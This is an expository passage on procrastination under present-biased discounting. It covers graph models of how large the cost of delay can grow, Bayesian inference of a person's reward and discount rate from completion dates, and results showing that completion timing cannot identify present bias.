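A person who puts off a one-day job loses some or all of its reward. With a longer project, they can also waste the work they have already done. In *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) study a project with two stages and no deadline. Each stage takes one period of effort, and finishing the second brings a benefit of v in every later period.

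For a very patient naive person, with δ close to 1, putting off a stage that takes effort c saves c(1 − β) at today's weights and loses one period's benefit, worth βv. The person does the stage only if c is less than βv/(1 − β). This is the waiting condition from the deadline task, with v in place of ε. Let β = 0.9 and v = 1, so that the limit is 9. The person completes a project with two stages that take 8.5 units of effort each. If the stages take 12 and then 5, they never start. If the stages take 5 and then 12, they do the first, fully intending to do the second, and never do it. Each project takes 17 units in total, and an equally patient time-consistent person would finish all three. O'Donoghue and Rabin also show that there is no limit to how much effort a naive person might put into the first stage of a project they never finish.

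People who can divide the work as they like tend to choose the worst division. Suppose a project takes twelve hours over two days, with at most eight hours on either day. A naive person wants to do as little as possible today, so they do four hours and leave eight. If each hour costs 1, β is 0.9 and v is 0.7, they will work at most 6.3 hours in a day, so they never do the remaining eight. They would have finished the project if someone had made them do six hours on each day.

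With a deadline, an agent who keeps delaying must eventually finish or quit. *Time-inconsistent Planning* gives the example of a student who must complete two small projects in a three-week course. A week with no project takes 1 unit of effort, a week with one takes 4 and a week with both takes 9. Passing is worth 16, and β is 1/2. The student does nothing in week one. In week two, leaving both projects to the last week seems to take 1 + 9/2 = 5.5 units, while doing one now and one next week seems to take 4 + 4/2 = 6, so the student waits. In week three, the work takes 9 units and the discounted reward is only 8, so the student drops out. If the teacher requires one project by the end of week two, the student does one that week and one the next, and passes.

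### How much delay can cost

Examples like these don't show how bad the damage can get. Kleinberg and Oren use a graph model to answer that question for every possible task at once. A task is a network of points joined by one-way links, each with a cost. The agent must get from a start s to a goal t, and the links never lead back to a point it has left. At each point, the naive agent adds the full cost of the next link to β times the cost of the rest of the route. It takes the first link of the route with the lowest total, then recalculates at the next point.

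In this model, a one-job task has a point for each day, with one link to the next day and another to the goal. Suppose waiting takes no effort, but the effort the job takes starts at 1 and is multiplied by μ each day. To the agent, doing the job tomorrow seems to take βμ times as much effort as doing it today. If μ is less than 1/β, that factor is below 1 and the agent always waits. After n waits, the job takes μ^n. With β = 0.8 and μ = 1.2, that is 4.3 after eight waits and 237 after thirty. This version also has no option to give up, which would limit the loss. In the deadline task, by contrast, the loss grows by only ε a day.

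Cost cannot grow much faster than this. If the agent leaves the cheapest route, it must believe that the cost of the next link plus β times the remaining cost is no more than the cost of the cheapest route. The true remaining cost can therefore rise by a factor of at most 1/β with each step. In a network of n points, the agent's total cost is at most (1/β)^(n−2) times the lowest possible cost.

Kleinberg and Oren then proved that exponentially large losses require a structure they call a fan, which is a chain of points that are each also joined to one common point. In the one-job task, the days form the chain and the goal is the common point. If the agent's cost exceeds the best possible by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the network, the network must contain a fan whose size is a fixed share of the whole. The fan may appear only after merging neighbouring points and ignoring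 the direction of the links. Tang and colleagues later tightened the result. If the ratio of costs exceeds (1/β)^(k−2), where k here counts points, the network must contain a fan with a chain of k points.

The theorem does not work in reverse, because a task can contain a fan without causing a large loss. The deadline task is a fan, yet the naive agent with R = 8 loses only 0.8 of a possible 7. A fan gives the agent repeated chances to put the job off, but the loss is large only if the cost of delay also builds up. Intermediate deadlines help because they remove some of those chances. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) studies how a teacher or platform can make limited changes to a network so that the agent completes a chosen set of steps.

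Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, proved that a sophisticated agent's total cost is at most 1/β times the lowest possible cost, whatever the size of the network. With β = 0.8, that is at most 25 percent extra. The cost is also bounded for agents who overestimate their own bias, with a limit that depends on the bias they believe they have. But if they underestimate it even slightly, their extra cost can grow exponentially with the size of the network, as it can for a fully naive agent.

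### What changes when δ is below 1

Most work on the graph model sets δ to 1, which values a reward in a year the same as one next week. In *Delta Matters*, Akagi and Kurashima (2026) drop this assumption for tasks that people can do bit by bit, such as exercising for 30 hours in a month. The agent has T days to reach a goal and receives a reward at the end if it succeeds. The effort needed each day is that day's progress raised to a power above 1, so spreading the work evenly takes the least total effort. Like the naive agent, this one makes a full plan each day and follows only the first step.

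Akagi and Kurashima derive an exact formula for its progress. If the power is 2 and m days remain, including today, the agent does this share of the outstanding work:

βδ^m / (βδ^m + δ + δ² + … + δ^(m−1))

In a ten-day task, an agent with β = δ = 1 does a tenth of the work each day. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, it does 5 percent on day one and plans to do about 10.5 percent on each remaining day. It makes a similarly optimistic plan each day and ends up with 28 percent of the work on day ten, provided the reward is large enough to stop it quitting. Lowering δ to 0.9 raises the day-ten share to 36 percent. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.9 leaves only 15 percent for day ten, as it planned from the start.

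The formula also gives the conditions for quitting partway. For each δ there is a threshold for β below which some combination of goal and reward will make the agent start and then give up. This threshold rises as δ falls, so less patient agents are more prone to quitting. For the ten-day task with a power of 2, the threshold is about 0.57 when δ = 1, about 0.59 when δ = 0.9, and above two-thirds when δ = 0.5. An exponential discounter never quits partway, whatever its δ, so impatience makes quitting more likely only in an agent with a present bias.

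### One job, several schedules

The table lists some of the agents that might face the original job. The reward, effort and waiting cost are the same in every row.

| Agent | Day it works |
|---|---|
| Undiscounted | 1 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.2 | 1 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.1 | Never |
| Naive hyperbolic, k = 3 | 1 |
| Naive hyperbolic, k = 4 | 9 |
| Naive hyperbolic, k = 7 | Never |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic, k = 4 | 1 |
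| Sophisticated hyperbolic, k = 5 | 2 |
| β = 0.8, δ = 1, expecting 0.8 | 3 |
| β = 0.8, δ = 1, expecting 0.85 | 9 |

An observer who sees someone work on day one cannot tell whether that person is patient or is steeply biased toward the present and aware of it. Kleinberg and colleagues found a small network in which a sophisticated agent, meaning one aware of its bias, takes the same route as an unbiased agent if it multiplies present costs by ten, but a different route if it multiplies them by two. Hyndman and Bisin show that without a deadline, sophisticated hyperbolic agents behave as if they were time-consistent.

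The opposite mistake is to infer that people want different things because they act at different times. In this table, R is 8 for the agent that finishes on day one, the one that finishes on day nine and the one that never does the job.

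## Estimating reward and discount rate from each day's choice

An observer has to infer how much someone values the job, and how steeply they discount the future, from the days on which they waited. In *Modeling Agents*, Evans and his co-authors make this inference one day at a time, so the estimate on day three uses only what the person has done so far.

### Two models of one person

For the deadline task, Bayes' rule gives each candidate agent this probability after the choices a₀ to aₙ:

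P(R, α, k | a₀, …, aₙ) ∝ P(R) P(α) P(k) · ∏ C(aᵢ; sᵢ, 0)

The last term is the product of the probabilities that this candidate would make each observed choice. C is the softmax rule and sᵢ is the state in which the person made choice i. The delay is 0 because these are real choices, not imagined ones.

The textbook's general formula also covers the agent's beliefs, whether it is naive or sophisticated, and how far ahead it plans. The deadline experiment holds these fixed. Every candidate knows the rules of the task, and every discounter is naive. The observer also knows that w is 1 and ε is 0.1, which leaves three unknowns.

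| Parameter | Possible values | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1/8 each |
| α | 0.1, 1, 10, 100, 1000 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 |
| k in the Possibly Discounting model | 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 | 1/5 each |
| k in the Optimal model | 0 | 1 |

The two models differ only in k. The Possibly Discounting model includes every agent in the Optimal model, so it still allows the inference that someone does not discount at all.

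In the coded data, the person waits eight times and works on day nine, but the textbook's commentary describes missing a good option nine times out of ten.

When only the last chance remains, the Optimal model gives a probability of 0.005 that the person will do the job, and the Possibly Discounting model gives about 0.2. After the person does the job, the Optimal model implies that they value it highly and choose almost at random. In the Possibly Discounting model, the estimate of R rises and the estimate of the noise barely changes.

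The Optimal model gives odds of 200 to 1 against a last-minute finish, which few people who have taught a class would do. The arithmetic is correct, so the problem must be the model's list of candidates.

### How the Optimal model comes to rule out a finish

If the observer were sure that an undiscounted person made no mistakes, a single wait would prove that R was 0.5, the only reward on the list too small to justify the effort. Noise makes the conclusion more gradual. Summing over the eight rewards and five noise levels gives these approximate figures for the Optimal model:

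| Waits so far | Probability that R is 0.5 | Probability of working on day nine if the job is still undone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.005 |

An undiscounted agent with R = 8 and α = 1 works each day with a probability of about 0.55, so it waits eight times in a row only about once in 500 attempts. With α = 100 it would almost never do this. A reliable agent with R = 0.5 waits every time. Each wait is therefore evidence that the agent cares little about the reward rather than that it chooses noisily, and after eight waits few other explanations remain plausible.

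When the person finally does the task, that rules out the reliable, indifferent agents, because they would almost never work by mistake. Only very noisy agents remain. The expected value of α falls from several hundred to below 1, which describes someone who chooses almost at random each morning and happened to wait eight times in a row.

The expected reward rises from about 0.5 to nearly 5, but the prior average was already 4.4, and the seven rewards large enough to justify the work average 5. Such noisy choices contain hardly any information about R, so the observer has learned little about the person except that the job was probably worth doing.

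The mistake also affects the next prediction. For a second job of the same kind, the Optimal model's predicted probability of another eight waits would be well under 1 percent.

### Counting the discounters by hand

Noise matters less in the Possibly Discounting model, and most of the model's behaviour can be seen without noise. Eight rewards and five discount rates give 40 candidate combinations, which the waiting and last-day conditions divide into three groups.

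| k | Works on day one | Waits, then works on day nine | Never works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | R = 2 to 8 | None | R = 0.5 |
| 0.5 | R = 2 to 8 | None | R = 0.5 |
| 1 | R = 3 to 8 | None | R = 0.5, 2 |
| 2 | R = 5 to 8 | R = 4 | R = 0.5, 2, 3 |
| 4 | None | R = 6, 7, 8 | R = 0.5, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Number of candidates | 24 | 4 | 12 |

Sixteen candidates wait on day one, and four of them work on the last useful day. An observer who has seen only waiting should therefore put the chance of finishing at 4/16, or 0.25. The observer can estimate R and k from the same count.

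| Observed so far | Candidates left | Mean R | Mean k | Candidates that would work on day nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 27 |
| One wait | 16 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Eight waits | 16 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Eight waits, then work | 4 | 6.25 | 3.5 | 4 |

When the person first waits, the estimate of the reward R falls and the estimate of the discount rate k rises, because waiting rules out candidates with a large reward and mild discounting. When the person finishes the task, both estimates rise, because finishing rules out candidates whose reward was too small to get them to work even on the last day. Those included every remaining candidate with k below 2.

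The waits between the first day and the last useful day don't change the estimates if the agent is noiseless. Such an agent keeps waiting once it has waited the first time, so all 16 candidates predict the second and third waits with certainty. In the full model, the later waits are evidence against noise, since a candidate with α = 0.1 loses about half its weight each day. They make the observer more confident that the person is waiting for a reason, but provide little evidence about which reason.

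Noise also accounts for most of the gap between the hand count's 0.25 and the textbook's figure of about 0.2. With α = 10, the agent with R = 8 and k = 4 has about a 6 percent chance of waiting eight times in a row, because it only slightly prefers waiting. An equally noisy agent with R = 0.5 and no discounting has a 99 percent chance. A long delay is therefore stronger evidence that a person does not want the job than that they nearly started it several times.

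A prediction of 0.2 or 0.25 may still seem low for such a familiar pattern. The textbook explains that the person might be an undiscounted agent who does not care, or might discount so steeply that they will not work even on the last day. The second group is much larger in the hand count. Of the 12 candidates that never work, five have R = 0.5, so the job was not worth doing for them at any discount rate. The other seven have rewards of 2 or more and would have done the job on day one if they did not discount.

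After eight waits, the count gives a probability of 11/16 that the job is worth doing by the person's own undiscounted values, but only 4/16 that they will do it. Under the Optimal model, the first probability is below 0.01. The disagreement about what the person wants is much larger than the forecasts for day nine would suggest. It also matters more to an observer who wants to help, because a reminder could help a person who values the job and is about to miss the deadline, but would annoy someone who is indifferent.

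Once the job is done, each of the four remaining candidates would also leave the next such job until the last useful day. In the full model, the expected value of α stays at several hundred throughout, so the observer expects the habit to continue.

### When the work never comes

In this experiment, we can infer that the reward is large because the agent finishes the task. In slides for a conference talk, Evans and colleagues presented an earlier case in which the agent does not finish. A friend asks for comments on a paper that is due in eight days. The agent can do nothing or promise to help. After promising, it loses ε each day until it does the work. Doing the work brings a one-time loss of 1 and then a gain of R on every remaining day. In the data, the agent promises at once and never writes the comments.

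A noiseless optimal agent would not make that promise, because without the work it brings only the small daily loss, so the optimal model has to infer high noise. A naive discounter makes the promise sincerely and then puts the work off each day. Even the model that allows discounting ends with a low estimate of R, though it is higher than the optimal model's because steep discounting explains part of the failure.

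The textbook chapter applies the same method to short-sighted planning. Someone who likes champagne chooses repeatedly between an option that always gives chocolate and an untried one. They believe the untried option has a 30 percent chance of giving champagne and otherwise gives nothing. They choose the chocolate. If many turns remain, trying the other option once would be worthwhile, because if it gave champagne, they could choose it on every later turn. An observer who assumes good planning therefore infers a stronger liking for chocolate the more turns remain. An observer who allows for short-sightedness can explain the choice without that stronger liking, and the difference between the two estimates grows with the number of turns.

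Kumar's summary of the research project behind this work, *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (2016), reports that such mistakes can become arbitrarily bad. The deadline task partly limits them, because the person eventually finishes, which contradicts the mistaken estimate of R. If the person had given up on day nine, an observer using the Optimal model would have had no reason to doubt that estimate.

### Comparing the estimates with human judgement

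No one can observe a person's true R directly, so these estimates have to be checked against something else. Kumar reports that the researchers treated human judgements as a "gold standard", at least for simple everyday situations, and surveyed hundreds of people online. The survey used the restaurant walks, which the first group of participants explained by temptation. The deadline experiment relies instead on the reader's intuition.

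Two further experiments in the restaurant study give less support to temptation as an explanation. In the second, new participants had not seen the walker's earlier visits to the café and did not know whether the walker's information was accurate. They wrote their own explanations, 31 for the naive walk and 40 for the sophisticated one, and mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. For example, the walker might have liked the second doughnut shop better or not known that the first one was open.

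The model's three highest-scoring explanations were the same as the participants', and it also gave time inconsistency a lower score than false beliefs or preferences. Evans and colleagues explain that temptation produces these walks only for a narrow range of utilities. The café has to be attractive enough for the walker to set out towards it, but not so attractive that they can walk past the doughnuts. An explanation that works only for a few settings scores lower under Bayes' rule.

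The same penalty applies in the deadline task, where only four of the 40 candidates finish at the last minute. The observer favours time inconsistency there because it has so few alternatives to consider. If the candidates included people who learned of the job on day eight, or who had been ill all week, the evidence for discounting would be weaker.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw all three walks and judged which restaurant the walker preferred. The café got 54 percent, close to the model's probability of 0.59. Evans and colleagues give a margin of 7 percentage points, which is wide enough to include an even split. The usual 95 percent margin for 50 independent yes-or-no answers would be nearer 14. The result is therefore weak evidence that people think the walker prefers the café, but good evidence that they do not simply count visits, since the walker went to the doughnut chain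 twice and the café once.

### When a wrong model is worse than no model

If the true reward is 8, an observer using the Optimal model before the deadline would estimate it less accurately than one who ignored the person's behaviour and kept the prior. The prior gave 8 a probability of 0.125, but after eight waits the Optimal model gives it about 0.001.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) gave simulated agents various biases, including hyperbolic discounting, and measured how much probability an observer assigned to the true reward after watching them. They used simulated agents because experimenters cannot assign a bias to a real person or check an inferred reward without knowing the true one. Their basic test used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward settings. An observer who treated biased agents as rational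 with softmax noise could do worse than one who simply kept the prior.

In many cases the observer did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it assumed the wrong strength. When agents were short-sighted, assuming even the wrong kind of short-sightedness worked better than assuming noisy rationality. This is encouraging for the deadline task, because no real person's k will be exactly 2 or 4. A naive agent with R = 6 and k = 3 would wait eight times and then work. The observer's list doesn't include that discount rate, but the hand count would still give an estimate of 6.25 for the reward.

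However, the Possibly Discounting model does not always improve on the prior. If the true reward is 8, the probability of that value in the hand count falls from 0.125 to about 0.06 while the person waits, and rises to 0.25 only when the person finishes. An observer who uses this model and must act on day eight still underestimates this person's reward, though far less than one who uses the Optimal model.

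Chan and colleagues also found that biased agents can reveal more about their rewards than rational ones. In one simulation, a driver had to merge between two cars, and an observer had to work out which of four reward settings the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead drove in much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes overtook by going off the road, but only when they cared a lot about speed. Their bad driving gave the observer about half the information needed to identify the setting.

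The deadline task has the same property. Among undiscounted agents, the seven with rewards from 2 to 8 all work on day one, so the observer can distinguish them from the agent with R = 0.5 but not from each other. Among agents with k = 2, the three with the lowest rewards never work, the one with a reward of 4 finishes at the last minute, and the four with the highest rewards work on day one. The completion date therefore gives 0.54 bits of information about R for the undiscounted agents and 1.41 bits for those with k = 2, where one bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

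This advantage depends on knowing k. An observer who has to estimate R and k together needs 5.3 bits to identify one of the 40 candidates, but a single noiseless job gives only 1.3 on average. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of calculation to choose tasks before collecting any data. In its simulations of people planning through a branching set of options, no single task was best for every purpose. By the same reasoning, a deadline task is good for distinguishing a procrastinator from a prompt worker, but much less useful for measuring either one's reward.

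### How the list of candidates affects the answer

The figure of 0.25 depends on which rewards and discount rates the observer considered possible. Removing R = 0.5 from the list raises it to 4/11, or 0.36. Removing k = 4 instead lowers it to 1/8. Neither change seems unreasonable, and the person's behaviour is the same in both cases.

The estimates after the finish are even more sensitive to the list of candidates. Three of the four remaining candidates have k = 4, the highest rate on the list, which suggests that the list ends too soon. Suppose the observer adds k = 8 and allows whole-number rewards up to 16. Eleven candidates, instead of four, now fit a last-minute finish. The mean estimate of R rises from 6.25 to 10.5, and that of k from 3.5 to 6.4. The two rise together because someone who discounts more steeply needs a larger reward to do the job on the last day. Watching the person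 finish more jobs like this one at the last minute would not show which of the eleven candidates is right.

Assuming that every discounter is naive also affects the results. None of the sophisticated agents with the textbook's rewards and discount rates waits until day nine and then works, but about a dozen of them never work. If the observer considered sophisticated agents as likely as naive ones, the predicted chance that the person finishes would fall from 0.25 to about 0.15. Finishing would then be strong evidence that the person was naive.

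Leaving sophisticated agents out of the model does more harm when the person is sophisticated. With k = 4 and R = 7, a sophisticated agent does the job on day three. No noiseless candidate in the Possibly Discounting model does that, so the observer has to treat a deliberate schedule as a mistake. With k = 4 and R = 8, a sophisticated agent works on day one. The hand count would then give a mean k of 0.73, and the observer would take a steep discounter who knows their own weakness for a fairly patient person.

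### Causes of delay that are not on the list

Discounting is only one possible reason for delay. Suppose someone who doesn't discount forgets the job every day until a reminder arrives on the last useful day. Their record would be identical to the one in the experiment, and the hand count would give them a discount rate of 2 or 4. The estimate of R might be close, but the resulting advice would be far off. A forgetful person needs an earlier reminder. A small penalty for each day's delay might help a discounter, but it would only leave the forgetful person worse off.

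Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, show that an observer can estimate a memory limit much as the textbook estimates k. Their simulated agent plans well, but its memory fades, so it acts on mistaken beliefs about where things are. Their method uses up to 100 steps of navigation to recover both the strength of the limit and the agent's changing beliefs. By comparison, a single deadline task offers only nine choices, eight of which are the same.

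*A Computational Model of Self-Signaling in Procrastination* makes a broader criticism of discounting models, arguing that they capture the impulsiveness of procrastination but struggle to explain which tasks people put off, why procrastination often feels bad, and when people finally start. Self-signalling means treating one's own actions as evidence about oneself. Someone might avoid an essay because a poor result would be unwelcome news about their ability, but promptly fill in an equally tedious tax form. A model with one k for both would have to explain the difference by giving the two tasks different rewards.

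The criticism about starting times applies to the deadline task because the Possibly Discounting model can explain a start on day six only as noise.

Misidentifying the cause of procrastination can lead to harmful help. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018) modelled people as having two decision systems. Standard inference, which assumes a single rational actor, could get their goals wrong and recommend interventions that made them worse off. In the deadline task, an assistant using the Optimal model might remove the job from the person's list on day eight because they clearly did not seem to want to do it. If R is 8, that would deprive them of a net gain of 6.2 the next day.

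One response is to learn the bias from data instead of choosing it in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) explored this approach in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, because any bias a researcher writes down will be only roughly right. According to Chan and colleagues, it improved only very slightly on assuming noisy rationality, which Shah and colleagues attributed to their learned planner being less reliable than exact planning.

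Another response is to estimate the bias when the reward is already known. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) does this for simulated drivers who attend to only part of a traffic scene. The method recovers their attentional biases reliably, but the paper leaves joint estimation of rewards and biases for later work. In the procrastination case, if the observer knew that R was 4, a last-minute finish would leave k = 2 as the only candidate. Without knowing R, the observer has to make assumptions about people in general, and the estimates will be no better than those assumptions.

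### A person who is still learning

All of these calculations assume that the person chooses in the same way throughout, but people change, partly because they notice how their earlier plans turned out. Suppose someone leaves one job until day nine, regrets it, and does the next on day one. In the hand count, none of the four candidates that finish on day nine is among the 24 that work on day one. An observer who assumes that R and k stay fixed must therefore attribute at least one of the dates to noise, even though the person learned from the first job.

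In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier methods, including that of Evans and colleagues, assume fixed behaviour. The 2026 paper studies an observer who watches someone discover which options are good, such as a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. The observer sees the choices but not the rewards, and how much the observer can infer depends on how the person learns.

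A no-regret learner's average loss, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks to zero over time. If an observer assumes that the learner's last choice is best and acts on that, the observer's total loss is at most slightly more than the learner's own. But the observer cannot in general discover how much the learner values the other options. Someone who orders the same dish every day might dislike everything else on the menu, or might like every dish equally. Both fit the orders perfectly, so watching for longer does not show which is true.

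The other kind of learner follows the softmax rule, using estimates of the rewards that become accurate over time. It never stops choosing the worse options occasionally, and it chooses the slightly worse ones more often than the much worse ones. The observer can therefore convert frequencies into values. For two options x and y,

R(x) − R(y) = (1/α) · ln(frequency of x / frequency of y)

If α is 1 and the person chooses x on 73 percent of occasions, x is worth about 1 unit more than y. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a limit on the observer's error. The average error shrinks towards zero if the learner improves quickly enough and keeps trying every option. The observer must know α to use the formula, but the deadline experiment has to estimate it.

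A naive procrastinator fits neither description. With R = 8 and k = 4, it loses 0.8 on every job by finishing on day nine instead of day one. If it never learns, its average loss stays at 0.8, so it is not a no-regret learner. Its choices also don't approach those of an undiscounted softmax agent, because it keeps waiting on day one however many jobs it has done. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave learners with such human limitations to future work. An observer of a real procrastinator would have to estimate both how much the person cares about the job and how fast they are becoming aware of the habit.

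## What completion dates cannot reveal about preferences

Watching someone for longer does not always show what they want. A model's parameters are identified if enough data would single out one set of values for them. Suppose an observer watches the same person do hundreds of identical jobs, and the person finishes every one on the last useful day, makes no random errors and never learns from experience. The observer has then learned everything completion dates can show, but still has to estimate both the reward and the discount rate.

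### How large a reward a last-minute finish implies

If a naive hyperbolic discounter finishes at the last minute, R lies in the band already derived, between w(1 + k) + εN and w(1 + 2k) − ε(1 + k)/k. As k increases, the upper edge rises about twice as fast as the lower edge, so the band moves up and widens. With w = 1, ε = 0.1 and N = 8, the edges are as follows.

| Discount rate k | Lower edge for R | Upper edge for R | Width |
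|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 4.85 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 8.88 | 3.08 |
| 8 | 9.8 | 16.89 | 7.09 |
| 16 | 17.8 | 32.89 | 15.09 |

The discount rate k must be above 1, so the reward R must be above 2.8, but every R above 2.8 is consistent with some k. For example, a reward of 100 is consistent with any k between about 49.6 and 98.2.

As with the textbook's list of candidates, the estimate of R therefore depends on the highest k the observer considers. Suppose the observer starts by treating every k up to some maximum as equally likely, and every R as equally likely over a range that covers all the bands. After any number of last-minute finishes, the mean estimate of R is 5.8 if the maximum k is 4, 9.8 if it is 8, and 17.8 if it is 16.

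Under β–δ discounting with δ = 1, the size of the reward, R, does not affect the decision to wait, so a last-minute finish sets no upper limit on R. With β = 0.8, any reward above 2.05 is consistent with the completion dates. An observer can't tell from those dates which discount curve is right, so any maximum they report for R depends partly on the curve they chose.

### Units and noise

Utility has no natural unit. A reward of 8 matters eight times as much as the effort in this task because we set w to 1. If we double w, ε and R and halve α, every choice probability stays the same, since the softmax rule depends only on α times the difference in utility. An agent with w = 1, ε = 0.1, R = 8 and α = 10 is therefore indistinguishable from one with w = 2, ε = 0.2, R = 16 and α = 5.

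*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people travel, describes the same trade-off between the scale of rewards and the scale of noise. This trade-off matters when comparing people. Two students may both finish their essays on the last day, and the observer may estimate R as 8 for both, but one may find the work twice as unpleasant as the other does and care twice as much about the mark.

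The noise can also be interpreted in two ways. In the textbook's model, a softmax agent sometimes picks the worse option by mistake. Economists often derive the same formula from an agent that always picks the best option, but whose utilities vary from day to day for reasons the observer can't see. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two research traditions and shows how closely their mathematics matches.

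An agent facing a deadline has a reason to act now if it expects to make mistakes later, but a reason to wait if the effort required varies from day to day, because tomorrow may be easier.

### When some days are easier than others

Suppose the job takes 1 unit of effort on a quiet day and 3 on a busy day. One day in ten is quiet, and the person learns each morning which kind it is. R is 8, ε is 0.1 and day nine is still the last useful day. The person does not discount and makes no mistakes.

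If day eight is busy, working that day takes 3 units of effort. Waiting lowers the reward by 0.1 and leaves an expected effort of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8. The total is 2.9, which is less than 3, so the person waits. Waiting is even more attractive on earlier days because there are more chances of a quiet day. On a busy day one, working brings a net gain of 5, while waiting is worth about 5.57. Economists call this extra 0.57 the option value of waiting.

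The person therefore works on the first quiet day, or on day nine if no quiet day comes. The probability of finishing is 10 percent on day one, 9 percent on day two, and so on down to 4.8 percent on day eight, then 43 percent on day nine. A last-minute finish is therefore by far the most likely outcome, even though this person is patient, consistent and careful.

A finish on day nine was certain under each of the four last-minute candidates in the hand count. One such finish therefore favours any of them over this person by only 2.3 to 1. Watching more jobs would help distinguish this person from those candidates, because this person finishes more than half of jobs early and they never do.

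However, observing more jobs would not distinguish this person from a procrastinator who also has quiet and busy days. A naive β–δ agent with δ = 1 and any β from 0.42 to 1 makes the same choices on every day of this task. With β = 0.8, working on day one is worth −1 + 0.8 × 8 = 5.4 if the day is quiet and 3.4 if it is busy, and the agent expects waiting to be worth 4.46. So the agent works if the day is quiet and waits if it is busy, as the patient person does.

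### Any pattern of dates can fit any present bias

The problem is general, although that example depends on convenient numbers. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) studies a person who can do a task once before a deadline and incurs a penalty for missing it. Each day the person learns how burdensome or rewarding the task would be that day, but not on later days. The person discounts quasi-hyperbolically and may be naive, sophisticated or somewhere in between.

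The setup gives the observer several advantages. The observer knows the exact probability that the person completes the task on each day if it is still undone, and knows that the daily payoffs are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Without this last assumption, any record would be easy to explain. If 30 percent of people do the task on Tuesday, we could suppose that it takes no effort for 30 percent of people on Tuesdays.

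Their first theorem shows that the probability of completing a task that is still undone never falls as the deadline approaches, whatever the person's β, δ or degree of naivety. The reason is easiest to see for a task that always takes effort. On the last day, the alternative to working is the penalty. On the day before, waiting leads either to the same penalty a day later or to doing the task on the last day, if the effort is then preferable to the penalty. Waiting is therefore at least as attractive on the day before as on the last day, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day.

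This model therefore predicts a rush before the deadline for everyone, including people with no present bias. The rush may not show in the raw number of completions per day, because fewer people still have the task to do by then.

Heidhues and Strack then proved the converse. For any sequence of completion probabilities between 0 and 1 that never falls, and any β and δ, some distribution of payoffs will make a sophisticated person with those preferences behave that way. The same is true of a fully naive person, though the formal statement assumes δ is below 1. The observer therefore learns nothing about β, δ or sophistication from completion dates alone.

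A two-day task with δ = 1 shows how this can happen. Suppose 20 percent of people do the task on day one, and 60 percent of the rest do it on day two. Missing the deadline brings a penalty of 10 the next day. The table gives two explanations for these completion rates.

| | Easy day (20% of days) | Ordinary day (40%) | Hard day (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort if β = 1 | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| Effort if β = 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 6 |

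With β = 1, people do the task on day two unless the day is hard, in which case they prefer the penalty. On day one, the expected effort or penalty from waiting is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.4, so they work only if the day is easy.

With β = 0.5, the penalty of 10 feels like 5 on day two, so people again do the task unless the day is hard. On day one, waiting feels like 2.85 to a sophisticated person and 2.05 to a naive person, who wrongly expects to work even on a hard day. Both work on day one only if the day is easy, so all three kinds of people produce the same 20 and 60 percent.

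For longer tasks, the proof needs a single distribution that works for every day. Finding one is difficult because changing the chance of an easy day also changes the value of waiting on every earlier day. For a sophisticated person, Heidhues and Strack set the possible payoffs equal to the values of waiting on each day, which turns the problem into a set of linear equations. For a naive person, they guess the values of waiting, build a distribution that gives the right completion probabilities, and calculate the values of waiting that follow from it. They then show that for some guess, the calculated values equal the guessed ones.

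The impossibility theorem concerns β–δ discounting rather than the hyperbolic curve, and it does not cover partially naive people. But the same obstacle exists under both curves, because a change in the effort required can offset a change in impatience.

In this setting, even a sophisticated person with a strong present bias never wants an earlier deadline, because it would remove a day on which the task might have been easy. If an observer offered earlier deadlines and nobody accepted, the observer could not conclude that everyone was time-consistent.

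### How an assumed distribution produces an estimate

Researchers who estimate present bias from completion dates usually assume that daily effort follows some standard distribution. This gives them a definite answer, but Heidhues and Strack show how much it can depend on the assumption. In one example, a person has five days to do a task and is time-consistent, with β = δ = 1. The daily payoffs are spread evenly around zero. The observer knows the exact completion probabilities, the true value of δ, and the mean and standard deviation of the payoffs, and has to guess only the shape of the distribution.

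| Assumed shape | Estimated β, assuming naivety |
|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 |

An observer who tried the four incorrect shapes and kept the best fit would choose the normal distribution and conclude that the person is naive, with β of about 0.82. The fit is so close that the observer could not detect the mistake from a realistic sample. In another version, where the person really is naive with β = 0.9, the estimates eventually move further from the truth as the observer sees more periods.

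The shape of the assumed distribution determines how quickly the option value of waiting should shrink as the deadline approaches. If people act more slowly than that distribution implies, the model can fit the data only by lowering β.

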